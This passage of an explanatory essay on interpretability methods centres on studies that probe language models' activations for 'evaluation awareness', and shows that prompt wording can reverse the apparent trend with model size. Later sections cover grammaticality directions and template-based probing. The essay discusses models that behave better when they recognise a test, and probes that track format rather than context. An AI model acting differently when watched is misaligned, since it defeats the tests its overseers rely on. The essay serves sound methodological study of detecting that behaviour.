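The order reflects how much of the text changes, which is a poor predictor of how much the result will change. In the best-documented case, only the wording around the task differed.

### Opposite trends from the same four models

Noël studied that case in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognised a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this recognition in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a prompt. The method works like this:

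1. Write some prompts that suggest a test and others that suggest deployment, meaning ordinary use.
2. Run the model on both sets and average the activations for each set, layer by layer.
3. Subtract the deployment average from the test average. The result defines a direction in the space of activations.
4. Run the model on other prompts, already labelled "test" or "deployment", and take the dot product of each prompt's activations with the direction.
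5. Measure how well these values separate the two labels.

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random prompt with one label gets a higher value than a random prompt with the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Noël scored each model by its best layer $\ell$:

$$\text{score} = \max_\ell\,\lvert \text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert$$

Two studies had used this method to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such pattern in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest, and in the Qwen 2.5 family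 it went up and down.

Noël suspected that the result depended on how the researcher worded the prompts in the first step. To check, Noël wrote six test framings, such as a benchmark or a trial watched by an oversight team, and six deployment framings, such as a private chat or a request from a live app. Pairing each test framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs. Noël wrapped each pair around the same task texts to get a direction, then scored all 36 directions on the same 400 labelled prompts.

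The table shows three of the 36 pairs for four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the oversight framing and differ only in the deployment framing. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
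| Request from a live app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who chose the first row would report that awareness grows with size, but would report that it shrinks if they chose the third.

Four points can easily give a strong correlation by chance, so Noël split the 400 scoring prompts in half and recalculated each pair's trend on each half separately. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78. So a given pair of framings tends to produce the same trend on different prompts, which chance wouldn't explain.

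Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest arose because different models scored higher under different framings. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.066 for the 36 rankings of the four models, while unrelated rankings would average about 0.03. Noël also wrote 12 versions of the procedure, which differed in details of the calculation but all fitted the published descriptions. In an analysis that included the choice of version, that choice accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

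*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests one reason framings might favour different models. In models' explanations of why a prompt looked like a test, cues such as formatting made up over 90% of the reasons for models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% for models near 12 billion. But three of Noël's four models are in the smaller group, so this difference can't explain much of the variation among them.

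### Why the stable part gave no warning

Noël also compared the directions themselves. Two directions built from the same framings but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The first figure follows almost entirely from the design. Suppose a prompt's activations are the sum of a part from the task text, $t_i$, and a part from the framing, $f$. Every task text appears in both framings, so it cancels in the subtraction:

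$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i + f_{\text{test}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i + f_{\text{dep}}) = f_{\text{test}} - f_{\text{dep}}$$

What remains depends only on the framings. A direction built from a single task text had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction built from all of them. On the question pairs that Manek released, whose wording varies from item to item, a direction built from a single item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction built from all items.

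Someone who checked the direction only on new task texts would have found almost perfect agreement, and might have concluded that the direction captured how the model represents being tested. Similarly, re-testing a finding with different words does not show how much a coefficient varies with the template or the context.

Probes that detect harmful requests similarly transferred better to later versions of a model than to new prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained them on base models and found that they worked about as well on two later versions of each model. But on an independent set of prompts, they lost much of their advantage over methods that use only the words, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

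In that study, the relevant direction rotated by up to 35 degrees between versions of a model, and the probes still worked. So Noël's 68-degree angle doesn't by itself prove that two framings capture different things. The reversals in the trend with model size are stronger evidence that they do.

### Could the score reflect the format of the prompts?

The 400 scoring prompts are also flawed because their labels can be predicted from their wording. Those labelled "test" are artificial multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. Noël trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it separated the two labels with an AUROC of 0.993 on unseen prompts. Words like "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

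This means that a direction sensitive to the format of a prompt can score well without any information about testing. It doesn't mean that word counts beat the direction, because the classifier was trained on the labels of the scoring prompts and the direction wasn't. To measure how well a direction can score without that information, Noël rebuilt the directions from Manek's question pairs after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. In eight comparisons, covering four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores on average.

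Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format separately from context. Devbunova trained a classifier on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish benchmark questions from user chats, then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the classifier's labels depended on layout.

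Devbunova next added rewritten requests and conversational test prompts to the training data, so that format no longer predicted the answer. The error rate on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This suggests that the activations contain information about more than format. But the new classifier may have learned to recognise the source of the prompts instead, because all the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, and all the test prompts came from elsewhere.

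### How far does the criticism go?

Noël's main results come from four models in one family. Noël repeated the experiment on two more families and got partly different results. Noël also wrote all the framings. Other researchers might choose more similar wordings, and framing would then account for less of the variance.

| Model family | Sizes tested | Range of correlations with size | Framing pairs with a positive correlation | Share of variance from the model |
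|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% |

In every family, scores rose with size for some framing pairs and fell for others. In OLMo-2, however, scores rose with size for five of the six pairs, and the model mattered considerably more.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to framing, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Both studies seem to have built their directions from the same collection of 203 question pairs, and they tested different models. The results from the 36 framings show that wording can produce either trend, but not that it caused this disagreement.

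Smaller differences in wording could still have contributed. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a researcher's blog post, notes that Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess between testing and deployment only when building the direction, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues also did so during scoring. In the post's tests, including this instruction when building the direction lowered the AUROC for Gemma 3 1B and substantially raised it for Gemma 3 4B. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, depended on the chat template used to format the prompts.

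Their main result held after the one correction that Noël could apply. Taking the best score across layers inflates it, and the inflation grows with the number of layers. Subtracting this effect lowered the correlation with size only from 0.60 to 0.56. The stricter check with swapped labels has not been done because it would require running all 15 models.

Manek's main claim, that the layer with the highest AUROC comes earlier in larger models, held up less well. When Noël resampled the scoring prompts, the position of that layer typically varied over about a quarter of the network, and in one case over 83% of it. This method can't locate the layer precisely enough to show whether its position shifts with model size, though it may well do so.

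Noël contacted both groups about two released score files with an ambiguous layout, because the sign of a published trend depends on how one reads them. Neither group appears to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

### A direction that did transfer

Li and Kim used almost the same method in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* and got a more encouraging result. They computed a direction by subtracting the average representation of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones, then checked whether a direction built from one kind of error could detect others. They tested 25 models, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

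Their main experiment used 40 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark of matched sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Each dataset covers one kind of contrast. For each dataset, Li and Kim built directions from 1,600 of its sentences and tested them on held-out sentences from the same dataset and on the other 39 datasets, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. A combination counted as a success if its accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels, by a margin of at least 5%.

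On average, 55.9% of combinations succeeded, ranging from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out combinations that involved the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points.

Overlapping vocabulary might explain some of this, so Li and Kim calculated the share of vocabulary that each pair of datasets had in common. They also compared sentence lengths and the models' representations. Accuracy was higher between datasets with more words in common, but it stayed well above the level for shuffled labels after they used a regression to remove the contribution of all three kinds of similarity.

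Such a correction assumes that overlap affects accuracy linearly. Testing on datasets with no content words in common would be more direct, and Li and Kim plan to use invented words.

They also tested several rival explanations:

- **Probability.** Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. Building directions from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered a model's average accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points.
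- **Plausibility.** Directions built from plausible sentences lost about one point of accuracy on implausible ones.
- **Other properties.** Only 11% of the grammaticality directions succeeded at detecting properties such as whether a sentence is true or easy to picture.
- **Language.** Directions built from English worked nearly as often in other languages as directions built from those languages in the Llama models, but much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

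The transfer is broad but not very accurate. In the five strongest models, successful directions classified about 67% of English sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study's conclusion is safer than that of the work on evaluation awareness, partly because the visible sign of an error varies across datasets, from a wrong verb ending to a misplaced word. A direction that tracked only one such sign would fail on most of the other datasets. In the evaluation awareness work's 400 scoring prompts, by contrast, the format matches the label almost perfectly.

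Second, Li and Kim mainly claim that the information is present, which requires only accuracy above a threshold. Ranking models is harder because a small shift in each score can change the order. Li and Kim did find that larger models had higher success rates, with size explaining 59% of the variation. But each model's rate summarises 1,600 combinations of sentences, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues built each model's directions from a single set of prompts.

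### From templates to natural text

Researchers compared templates with natural sentences before the dispute over evaluation awareness. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 language models' knowledge of facts by hiding a word and asking each model to fill it in. One template-based question is "Peter F. Martin (born ___)", and only the name changes from one question to the next. The template-free version hides the same answer in a sentence from Wikipedia.

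Two collections presented the same facts in both natural sentences and templates. In one, the models' first answer was right 21% of the time on average with natural sentences and 11% with templates. In the other, the figures were 9.4% and 2.5%. Natural sentences often contain extra clues, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that templates underestimate what the models know.

The rankings also changed. BERT-large came first in the second collection with both natural sentences and templates, but Bioformer, a model trained on biomedical text, came 7th with natural sentences and 15th with templates. Larger versions of a model generally beat smaller ones on natural sentences but sometimes lost to them on templates, so the apparent benefit of size depended on the wording, as it did with evaluation awareness.

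Shaier and colleagues suggest that the small number of templates partly explains the result. The second collection had only three, and almost all the correct answers came from one of them. However, the three templates cover different facts, which may differ in difficulty.

Features of natural text also tend to be correlated, which is the problem templates were meant to solve. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of short framings and tested it on real user chats and benchmark questions. The direction separated the chats from the questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. It therefore transferred from artificial to natural prompts, but chats and benchmark questions differ in format as well as purpose, so the result may have the weakness that Devbunova identified.

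For a pair regression, one compromise is to take sentences from real text and put every combination of subject and verb into each one, which keeps the predictors independent. Some combinations will be odd, so the researcher would need to choose words that fit.

### Matching the changes to the claim

A workable rule is to vary everything a claim does not specify, and to state in the claim everything that stayed fixed. The claim "MPNet weights subjects more than verbs" does not specify the words, the template, the surrounding text or the kind of writing, so it needs evidence from changes to all four. The narrower claim "In isolated sentences like 'The dog quickly vanishes', sharing a concrete noun raises MPNet's cosine more than sharing a verb" leaves only the words unspecified, so a lexical replication is the right test.

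Each kind of change needs several examples. Two templates are weak evidence for a general claim about templates, just as two word sets are for a claim about words. A single change can also be very mild. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested whether a model's representation of correct answers survives paraphrase, and found that correctness accounted for 17 times as much variance as phrasing. But the paraphrases only added openings such as "Simply put" to the same answer, so we can infer little from the result about answers in different words.

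Where possible, a re-test should also cover every combination of the changes. For example, using the same ten word sets in each of five templates, rather than in only one, would show whether the effect of new words depends on the template. If the claim compares encoders, the re-test should run every combination on each encoder.

When a finding fails a broader test, the researcher can often keep a narrower version of it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer was correct worked poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on, although probes trained separately on each task could still do well. The activations contained the information in every task, but its relation to them changed. Similarly, if the subject effect disappeared in questions, it could still be real in statements, and the researcher would only need to limit the claim to statements.
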